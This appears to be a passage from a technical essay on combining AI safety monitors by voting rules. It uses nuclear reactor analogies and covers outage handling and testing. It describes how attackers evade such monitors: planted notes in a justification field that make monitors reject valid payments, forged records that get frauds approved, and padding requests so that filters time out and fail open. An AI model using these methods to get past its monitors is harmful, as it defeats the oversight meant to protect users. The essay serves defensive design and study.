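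An attacker who learns from failures can also do much better than the formula predicts. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who can reuse a way past one defence in every later attempt. Under 1oo3, if each layer misses 10% of attempts, an attacker trying at random needs 1,000 attempts on average to get past all three layers at once. An attacker who can solve the layers one at a time needs about 10 attempts for each, or 30 in total. This requires knowing which layer blocked each attempt, so a developer has good reason not to tell users.

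### What limits on attempts change

In the same model, every attempt also gives the developer a chance to notice the attacker. If the developer detects 5% of attempts, an attacker who needs 30 attempts has a 21% chance of staying undetected, and one who needs 1,000 has practically no chance.

A service can limit repeated attempts by suspending an account after k blocks. If an attacker's attempts are independent, the probability that one succeeds before the suspension is 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ. A lower false-block rate allows a smaller k. With independent layers, a 1oo2 system that suspends accounts at the third block gives the attacker a 3.0% chance per account, and an average benign user reaches the third block after about 150 requests. A 2oo3 system that suspends accounts at the first block gives the attacker a 2.8% chance, and an average benign user reaches that block after about 3,400 requests.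 The 2oo3 system misses more harm on a single request, but it can protect about as well against repeated attempts while suspending legitimate users much less often.

These averages don't show that the toxicologist, whose false blocks recur, would lose her account in the first week. A limit per account also doesn't stop someone with many accounts. At 2.8% each, 35 accounts bring the attacker back to a 63% chance. The limit does nothing against text planted on a web page either, because each visit by an innocent user's agent gives the attacker another attempt.

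### Getting harm approved and getting legitimate work blocked

By the mirror rule, an attacker must keep N − M + 1 layers from objecting to get a harmful action through an MooN vote, and must make M layers object to block a legitimate one.

| Rule | Layers that must miss a harmful action | Layers that must flag a legitimate action |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2oo3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3oo3 | 1 | 3 |
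| 2oo4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3oo4 | 2 | 3 |

Blocking an action when any layer objects (a 1ooN rule) gives the best protection against harmful actions and the worst against obstruction. An attacker who wants harmless actions blocked needs to fool only one layer and can choose the one that is easiest to fool. Each layer the developer adds gives the attacker another possible target.

Suppose an attacker can make up to a layers miss a harmful action and up to r layers flag a legitimate one. The vote resists both if M is at least r + 1 and at most N − a, which is possible only if N ≥ a + r + 1. If one layer can miss and two can object falsely, the developer needs four layers and a 3oo4 rule. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, adds b layers that the attacker controls completely, so that they can err in either direction:

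N ≥ a + r + 2b + 1

The inequality treats the layers as interchangeable. If some of them read the same document, a single forgery may mislead every layer that reads it, and the number of layers is then a poor guide to how many separate attacks are needed.

### Twelve monitors and three records

Zanolini tested this on a simulated accounts department. An AI agent proposes to pay a supplier and attaches a free-text justification. Any one of three records is enough to check the payment: the invoice e-mail, the supplier's entry in the accounting system, or the supplier's own web portal.

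Zanolini made twelve monitors by running each of four small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B) once on each of three records. Every monitor saw the user's request, the proposed payment, the justification and its one record, then approved or rejected the payment. An attacker could therefore reach all twelve monitors through the justification, or four of them by changing one record. Some attacks aimed to get a fraudulent payment approved, and others to get a correct one rejected.

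Zanolini pre-registered a pilot with 2,200 test cases, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for success before collecting data. The pilot failed those criteria. Zanolini had listed every group of monitors that an attack misled, without separating wrong approvals from wrong rejections. Two of those groups together covered all twelve monitors, and under the theory behind the pilot, this meant no voting rule could be reliable. But both groups had wrongly rejected correct payments, and neither could have approved a fraud. Zanolini therefore separated the two kinds of error, wrote new hypotheses, and tested them in a second pre-registered study with 6,560 new cases and 111,752 verdicts.

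Wrong approvals and wrong rejections spread differently across monitors. An attack counted as misleading a monitor if the monitor gave the wrong verdict on at least half of the payments. Every successful fraud attack went through one record and misled only monitors that read it. Text in the justification alone never made a model approve more than 8.3% of the frauds used to develop the attack. The same field was very effective for obstruction. Each of the 38 notes aimed at one or two model families made Ministral reject at least half of the correct payments it targeted, whichever family it was written for. Of these notes, 17 misled Qwen, 9 misled Llama and none misled Gemma.

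When Zanolini hid the justification from a copy of the twelve monitors, no note caused more than 6.7% of correct payments to fail with any model. Hiding the justification removes the attack's route but does not make the models harder to persuade.

### Counting sources instead of votes

Zanolini's rule approves a payment if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different records. The table compares it with vote-counting rules on attacks that were not used to set the rules' parameters. The numbers in the rule names refer to objections, as elsewhere, although Zanolini's software counts approvals.

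| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve must approve (1oo12) | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Seven must approve (6oo12) | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Five must approve (8oo12) | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Weighted vote, the best counting rule | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Approvals must cover two records | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The 95% intervals are 0.3% to 1.8% for the two-record rule and 3.7% to 11.2% for the weighted vote, which weights each monitor by the log-odds of its accuracy. Nearly all the correct payments in this comparison carried an attack, so these figures don't measure the false-block rate for ordinary business.

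All four monitors that read a forged invoice can approve it, so a simple count is safe only if it requires at least five approvals. With the blocking notes, Zanolini found five sets of monitors wrongly rejecting a valid payment, none contained in another. Four of these sets left only three or four monitors approving, so a count of five would block the payment. The two-record rule would let it through, because the remaining approvers had read at least two records. Adding more models does not help the count, because a forged invoice would then get more approvals too.

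The result partly follows from the design, since a forged invoice cannot mislead a monitor that never sees it. The more informative finding is that the justification, which all twelve monitors read, hardly ever led to an approved fraud. This is plausibly because a justification cannot make the account numbers match, and a single doubt is enough for a rejection. If justifications could persuade monitors to approve frauds, monitors reading different records would fail together, and the two-record rule would no longer protect against fraud.

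The advantage also depended somewhat on how Zanolini split the attacks between setting the rules and testing them. On four other random splits, the two-record rule blocked 6.9 to 18.6 percentage points fewer correct payments than the best counting rule. When Zanolini left one model family's attacks out of the data used to set the rules, the advantage was 3.6 to 5.3 points. In three of four cases, it was below the 5-point threshold set beforehand for practical importance.

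### The worst-case condition that failed

An attacker can choose the most effective note, so a low average is not enough. Zanolini had therefore also pre-registered a worst-case condition. Under it, no fraud attack and blocking attack may between them mislead all twelve monitors. For the two-record rule, this means the monitors still approving after any blocking attack must have read at least two records.

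One note, optimised against Gemma, broke the condition by making ten monitors reject at least half of the correct payments. The other two monitors, Qwen and Gemma, both read the invoice, so a forged invoice can make them approve a fraud while the other ten reject it. The votes are then the same for a correct payment and a fraudulent one. No rule based on those votes can get both right, whether it counts votes, weights them or counts records. Six other notes, which Zanolini had designed specifically to break the condition, failed to do so.

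Zanolini had said in advance that this outcome would make the study's empirical part a negative result, and reports it as one. The two-record rule still blocks fewer payments on average, but this isn't guaranteed for these twelve monitors. An attacker who could choose among the study's 84 attacks blocked 10% of correct payments under the two-record rule, 60% under the weighted vote, and all of them under the seven-approval rule.

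A second pre-registered group of monitors included a rule engine, an ordinary program that compares the payment's fields with the accounting record. Persuasive text cannot change its result, but a forged record can make that result wrong. The rule engine still approved the payment under the note that had broken the condition, so the approvals covered both the invoice and the accounting record. With this group, the condition held for every measured attack. The two-record rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best counting rule.

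One rule engine cannot withstand every attacker. If someone persuades all the models and forges a different record, only the engine approves and the payment fails. To withstand b forged records as well as the persuasion of every model, a system needs 2b + 1 monitors that text cannot persuade, each with its own independent record. Withstanding one forgery therefore takes three rule engines, and Zanolini concedes that on this task they would make the language models unnecessary. Models are useful where a record is a letter or a web page, or where the check requires judgement.

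### Frontier models and the study's limits

Zanolini then tried some of the same attacks on larger models, without pre-registration. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon approved a fraud only when it matched a forged version of their own record. Notes planted in the justification never made them approve a fraud or block a correct payment, but a note planted in a record made Argon block one correct payment. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model much larger than the original four, rejected 45% of the correct payments that the justification notes targeted, so size alone evidently does not make a model resistant to planted text.

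When text cannot persuade the monitors, counting votes works as well as the two-record rule. If three such monitors each read a different record, 2oo3 is the same as the two-record rule. In the group with Opus and Astra, both kinds of rule made no errors on the test attacks, but requiring every monitor to approve blocked 31% of correct payments, because monitors that read a forged record reject the payment.

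Opus also rejected 30% of correct payments when the invoice contained a line that looked like a trace of tampering, even though the line gave no instruction. Astra, Argon and DeepSeek rejected none. Suppose a rule engine reads the accounting record, two models read the invoice and the portal, and each model independently rejects 30% of correct payments. The two-record rule approves 91% of correct payments, because approval from the engine and either model is enough. Requiring all three to approve reduces that to 49%.

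The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and it tests one invented task whose right answers appear in records. The small models had 4 to 9 billion parameters, and the attacker in both pre-registered studies was a 7-billion-parameter model. Before the pilot, Zanolini changed the monitors' instructions because Llama had approved 6 of 20 unattacked frauds when reading one of the records. He acknowledges that the new instructions plausibly created the clean separation between records. The attacks written for Opus cost about $76 to develop, and a determined criminal would spend more.

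### How often independent records exist

Two records protect better than one only if an attacker has to corrupt them separately. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) counts the fewest separate parties an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence for a fact. If a national sanctions list copies a United Nations entry, corrupting the UN entry removes both, so the two lists count as one source.

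Pandey and colleagues applied this count to 70,966 people and organisations under sanctions. After they merged lists from the same jurisdiction or body, about three-quarters of the entries had a single source and only about 15% had three or more. These source counts are upper bounds, because some of the remaining lists may copy one another. None of 450 software packages had three independent sources for its origin. They conclude that a fact with one source needs a trusted anchor outside the attacker's reach, such as a list of bank accounts the company verified when it first took on each supplier.

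They also propose to act only if all independent sources agree and otherwise to ask a person. This is 1ooN again, so one corrupted source can stop the action. To keep acting correctly when an attacker corrupts k sources, the system needs more than 2k sources in total.

### Misuse classifiers without a record to check

A classifier that screens chemistry questions has only the conversation as evidence, and the possible attacker wrote much of it. It has nothing like a supplier's bank details to compare with the request. Input and output classifiers read different texts, but the requester influences both. By Zanolini's count, all the layers therefore have one source, and a rule that required two sources would block everything.

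The experiment also leaves out the central case of misuse, in which the user is the attacker. Zanolini assumes that the user who gives the agent its task is honest and that the attack comes from the agent or a third party. The finding that persuasion hardly ever produced a harmful approval may not carry over either. Zanolini cites preprints from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which optimised text made monitors of coding agents overlook harm. In another preprint he cites, automated search got past several scanners even though any one of them could block on its own. He expects his results to apply to refunds, procurement and access rights, and less clearly to matters of judgement.

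Developers can still add evidence that the requester did not write. For a security test, a layer could check whether the owner of the target system has authorised it. For advanced biology, it could check the user's identity and employer, as verified-access programmes do. These checks can help distinguish a hospital's security team from a stranger with the same question. However, they cannot establish what a verified biologist will do with the answer, and they fail if someone steals her account.

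A system could also hide the requester's explanation from one layer, similar to hiding the justification. An invented profession or emergency could then not affect that layer's vote. But the layer would also miss honest explanations, so the nurse who asks about a lethal dose would probably be wrongly blocked more often.

The risk of obstruction depends on who writes the text that the layers read. In a chat service, a user gains little by getting her own request blocked, so a 1ooN rule, which blocks on any objection, is hard to abuse. An agent that reads e-mails and web pages is much more exposed, because any stranger who can get text in front of it can try to make one layer object. If a developer uses the same rule for both products, a stranger may be able to stop the agent at will.

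## Running and testing the system when a layer is out of service

A layer can go out of service because a classifier times out, a provider has an outage, or a developer takes the layer offline to update it. Until it returns, the remaining layers work under a different voting rule, which depends on how the system counts the missing verdict.

### Bypassed and tripped channels

Reactor operators can take a faulty channel out of service by bypassing it, so that it cannot vote to trip, or by setting it to "trip", so that it always does. Either way, it affects the vote as a stuck channel would. Bypassing one channel turns 2oo4 into 2oo3, and tripping one turns it into 1oo3. *RPS/SSPS*, a set of unofficial study notes for operators of the Salem nuclear plant, lists mixing up bypass and trip as a trap in licensing exams.

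The table shows what happens to the running example when one independent layer drops out.

| Normal rule | State of the missing layer | Remaining rule | Missed harms | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2oo4 | None missing | 2oo4 | 0.37% | 0.06% |
| 2oo4 | Bypassed | 2oo3 | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 2oo4 | Tripped | 1oo3 | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| 2oo3 | None missing | 2oo3 | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 2oo3 | Bypassed | 2oo2 | 19% | 0.01% |
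| 2oo3 | Tripped | 1oo2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 1oo2 | None missing | 1oo2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 1oo2 | Bypassed | 1oo1 | 10% | 1% |
| 1oo2 | Tripped | Blocks everything | 0% | 100% |

Under 2oo3, tripping the missing layer instead of bypassing it prevents 180 missed harms a day and adds about 198,000 false blocks, or 1,100 for each harm prevented. 2oo3 was the best three-layer vote for developers whose limit is between about 12 and 11,000 false blocks per missed harm prevented. Developers within that range can still need opposite settings for an outage. One with a limit of 100 should bypass the layer, and one with a limit of 5,000 should trip it.

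A 1oo2 system cannot treat an out-of-service layer as an objection, because one objection is enough to block a request and the system would block them all. At 10 million requests a day, that is about 417,000 blocked requests for every hour of the outage.

A two-stage check has a different problem because it is effectively 2oo2. If the second layer fails and its missing result counts as a pass, the check blocks nothing. If the missing result counts as a flag, the check blocks everything the first layer flags, which could include 10% of benign traffic, or a million requests a day. The developer can avoid both outcomes by preparing a higher emergency threshold for the first layer. In the bell-curve model, a threshold that flags 1% of benign requests instead of 10% lets the first layer work alone, but it misses 10% of harmful requests.

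### When a trip does damage

Whether operators should bypass or trip a channel also depends on what the trip does. According to the Salem notes, the plant's technical specifications (the operating rules in its licence) require operators to trip a faulty channel for most safety signals. For containment spray, which sprays water inside the building around the reactor, operators instead bypass the faulty channel to make a spurious spray less likely.

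One sensor can feed both kinds of signal. If operators at Salem take one particular containment pressure channel out of service, the vote that shuts down the reactor and starts emergency cooling goes from 2oo3 to 1oo2. The vote for containment spray goes from 2oo4 to 2oo3. A power loss in another channel then shuts down the reactor but does not start the spray.

An AI developer can make the same distinction, since wrongly suspending an account does more damage than wrongly withholding an answer. The system could therefore count a missing verdict as a vote to withhold an answer, but not as a vote to suspend the user.

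### What providers do when a filter is unavailable

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all document safeguards that fail open by default. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that if the filter for Azure OpenAI is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The response has the same success code as a filtered one, and only an error entry in the filter results shows that the filter did not run. Microsoft advises developers to check for that entry.

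The entry may be unreliable. A single unconfirmed forum post, *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, describes the error appearing while a blocklist was still blocking inputs. In that situation, an application that failed closed on the error would have blocked everything.

Google's Model Armor screens prompts and responses for Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the agent platform skips screening and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or does not exist in the region. Google says this is meant to keep the service available. However, a request that names a missing Model Armor template fails. Promptfoo, which makes testing tools, points out in its guide *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* that an answer without a block signal does not prove that screening ran. It recommends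 recording skipped checks separately from checks that found no problem.

By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library, which developers add to their own applications, treats a check that fails to run as if it had found no problem. The documentation calls this "fail-safe", whereas a reactor protection system that fails safe normally shuts the reactor down. The library's optional "fail-secure" mode raises an error when a check fails to run, so the application can stop the request.

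MuleSoft sells gateway software that can send traffic through Amazon's guardrails. By default, the gateway fails closed, rejecting the request if the call to the guardrail fails or takes longer than five seconds, but customers can set it to fail open. MuleSoft uses the same default with Azure's content safety service. Microsoft's own guardrails also use classifiers from that service, so the difference seems to be a product decision rather than a limit of the classifiers.

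A layer can also have no vote even though nothing has failed. When an agent in Microsoft's Foundry service has its own guardrail, that guardrail completely replaces the one on the underlying model. If the model's guardrail checks for violence and the agent's does not, the agent runs without that check. Some preview controls have no effect on agents, even when a developer has added them to the agent's guardrail. On Google's platform, project-wide screening starts in a mode that inspects traffic without blocking it, so the layer is bypassed in the vote until someone changes the setting.

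### Whether to fail open or closed

If no layer gives a verdict, failing open lets every harmful request through, and failing closed blocks every benign one. Failing closed is therefore better only if one missed harm is worse than blocking all the benign requests that arrive for each harmful one. There are about 10,000 benign requests per harmful one in the running example, but only 99 in a category where 1 request in 100 is harmful. A developer who considers one missed harm as bad as 1,000 false blocks should fail closed for that category and open for the rest. The system then needs a way to recognise the category that still works during the outage, such as a separate topic classifier or a keyword list.

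Falling back to an older model reduces the need to choose between blocking requests and letting them through. If the fallback prevents 80% of the harm and burdens benign users a tenth as much as a block, as assumed earlier, it is the best response when one missed harm is considered as bad as about 1,250 to 45,000 false blocks.

The case for failing open is strongest when the potential harm is mild and the outage is brief. Most of the traffic is benign, people may depend on the service, and the main model can still refuse harmful requests. Failing closed makes the most sense when the potential harm is severe, such as help with a biological weapon, or when the request itself causes the missing verdict. For example, if long documents make a classifier time out and the system fails open, an attacker can pad a harmful request to get it past the classifier. Rejecting that request doesn't affect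 other users, so even a service that fails open in a general outage can reject requests that time out while the classifier is working normally for everyone else.

General outages are harder to handle, because an attacker who can overload the classifier can get harmful requests through if the system fails open, or stop the whole service if it fails closed.

Whether to stop an agent when a safeguard layer is down depends largely on whether its work has already begun. Vencel's *An Investigation of the Reliability Performance of a System* analyses a design that shuts down the protected system whenever a test finds a fault in either of two redundant safety units, even though the other unit still works. This is practical for a research reactor, which can wait for repairs with little loss. In another of Vencel's examples, an airline can cancel a flight if the maintenance crew is on strike, but cannot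 suspend it if the pilot has a stroke in the air. Similarly, a developer whose monitor is down can hold back new agent tasks but may have to let running ones reach a safe stopping point.

### Time limits on a bypass

A bypass may be acceptable for an hour but not for a month. Technical specifications for US reactors set a required action and a deadline for a faulty channel, and they can restrict what the plant does in the meantime. In one example from the Salem notes, operators may not move the plant from cold to hot shutdown until they restore an out-of-service channel that protects the reactor from excess pressure at low temperatures. The plant also limits simultaneous bypasses automatically by opening all trip and bypass breakers if both trains have a bypass breaker closed for testing.

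An AI developer can build similar limits into the software. Each bypass would expire at a set time, after which the missing layer would count as an objection or the service would switch to an older model. The software would block a second bypass while the first was active, and the developer would not release a new model or admit more users until the layer was back. The expiry would also prevent staff who distrust the layer from leaving a temporary bypass in place permanently.

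The developer can set the time limit based on how many extra missed harms it is willing to accept. Under 2oo3, bypassing one layer in the running example adds 162 missed harms a day, or almost seven an hour. The system normally misses about 10,200 a year. If the developer accepts a 1% increase, it can bypass a layer for a total of about 15 hours a year.

### Detected faults that stopped the emergency pumps

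Finding a fault does not help if the system responds wrongly. *Probabilistic risk assessment studies for digital I&C*, a 2022 analysis by Tyrväinen from Finland's VTT research centre, models a fictional reactor whose emergency pumps must supply water when the main pumps fail. An "on" signal starts the emergency pumps, and an "off" signal stops them if the water level gets too high. A priority unit receives signals from the protection system, a backup system and the ordinary controls. Any "off" signal it receives outranks an "on" signal, and the protection system outranks the backup.

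The protection system sends an "off" signal if two of its four processing units vote for it, and a unit with a detected fault votes "off". Two detected faults can therefore stop the pumps when the reactor needs water. The backup cannot restart them, because its "on" signal has lower priority. If the faults go undetected, the protection system sends no signal, and the backup takes over. As a result, detected faults accounted for 99% of the protection system's hardware contribution to the overall failure probability, which was about 2 in 10,000 demands.

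Requiring three votes for "off" instead of two cut that probability by 21%, and letting "on" outrank "off" cut it by 43%. Tyrväinen also found that detected faults with a shared cause could stop both the main pumps and the emergency pumps that are then needed.

These results come from invented failure data and depend heavily on the design. Without the priority unit, detected faults rarely disabled the safety functions. In the international comparison that supplied the basic model, changing the vote after a detected fault had a negligible effect. Failures shared between the two halves of the protection system caused most of the risk there, and the data were based on eight-hour repairs. An AI filter that fails open without anyone noticing could be out of service for much longer.

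The same mistake is easy to make with agents. Suppose an agent disconnects hacked computers from a network, and its monitor sends it a stop command whenever the monitor has an internal error. If that command overrides all others, a monitor crash during an attack would disable the defence.

### How faults stay hidden

Under 1oo2, a silent layer is easy to overlook because the other layer keeps blocking. In the running example, the system still catches 900 harmful requests a day, down from 990. Total blocks fall by about half, from about 200,000 to 101,000, because nearly all of them were false. Users complain less, so the fault can look like an improvement.

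If one layer stops flagging requests under 2oo3, the system still blocks whatever the other two both flag. The number of harmful requests caught falls from 972 to 810 a day, but complaints won't reveal the failure because false blocks also fall, from about 3,000 to 1,000. A layer that gets stuck voting to block raises false blocks to 199,000 a day, and the resulting complaints will soon reveal it.

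### Testing each layer separately

Sending known harmful requests to the whole system may not reveal a failed layer, because another layer may block them. The developer has to send the test cases to each layer separately and record its verdict. As a simple test of Model Armor, Google's documentation suggests sending a prompt that violates the settings and checking that the response names Model Armor as the reason for the block.

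A few test cases are enough to detect a layer that has stopped working. A layer that misses 10% of harmful requests would miss five unrelated ones in a row only once in 100,000 tries, so if it lets all five through, it is almost certainly not running. The developer can send such cases every few minutes, along with some benign ones to detect a layer that blocks everything. Detecting partial deterioration takes far more cases. The developer needs about 250 harmful cases for an 80% chance of noticing that the miss rate has risen from 10% to 15%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Testing for joint misses requires the larger tests described earlier.

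Experience at nuclear reactors provides some evidence that frequent partial tests can find shared faults early. General Electric plants had to test 10% of their control rods every four months. The 1984 fault in the valves that insert the rods was followed by two less extensive ones in 1994, and a liquid thread sealant caused further shared failures. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission summary, the rod tests are believed to have helped reveal such problems before they became catastrophic. This is an engineering judgement, since the summary does not compare plants with different test schedules.

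Testing a small random sample is likely to reveal a widespread fault. If a developing fault has reached 20% of a reactor's 185 rods, a random test of 18 rods has about a 99% chance of including at least one affected rod. An AI developer could likewise run a different tenth of its test set every day. That would quickly reveal a fault that affects many kinds of request, but a fault confined to a single language might not appear until the test cases in that language are run.

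### Monitoring disagreement

A developer can check the layers continuously by comparing their decisions on live traffic. At Salem, a status lamp flashes when one train has started emergency cooling and the other has not. AI layers often disagree for good reasons, so the developer has to compare the disagreement rate with past rates instead of expecting it to be zero.

Monitoring only the disagreement rate can miss a layer that has stopped flagging requests. If two layers each flag 1% of benign requests independently, they disagree on about 2% of them. When one layer stops flagging, the rate falls to 1%, which is easy to see. But if half of each layer's false flags are on requests the other layer also flags, the two disagree on only about 1% when both are working, and the rate hardly changes when one stops.

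The number of requests that both layers flag is a better signal, because it drops to zero when either layer stops flagging. In the running example, this number is normally about 1,800 a day if the layers are independent and about 51,000 if they share half of each error. Even in the independent case, an hour without a joint flag would be a clear warning. Each layer's own flag rate then shows which one has stopped. A smaller change in any of these numbers is a reason to run the test cases, but it may only mean that users are asking different questions.

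This comparison requires both layers to judge the same requests. In a two-stage check, the developer can track the share of traffic that the first layer refers to the second, and send the second layer a random sample of the requests that the first one passed.

### Retesting after changes

A change to the model, the policy or a threshold can alter a layer's errors without causing an outage, and the developer may not know about the change. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* says that Amazon periodically updates the models behind its guardrails and applies the updates automatically, and it recommends that customers keep testing their guardrails. Running a fixed set of test cases every day gives the developer a chance to notice an unannounced update.

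After changing one layer, the developer has to test that layer and repeat the joint test of all the layers. A new version of a classifier can miss no more harmful requests than the old one but have more misses in common with the other layers. A new policy may also change which verdicts are right, so people have to relabel the affected test cases before comparing the old and new error rates.

For planned updates, the developer can avoid a bypass by keeping the old version's vote in place while the new version evaluates the same traffic in the background. The new version takes over once it has passed the tests.
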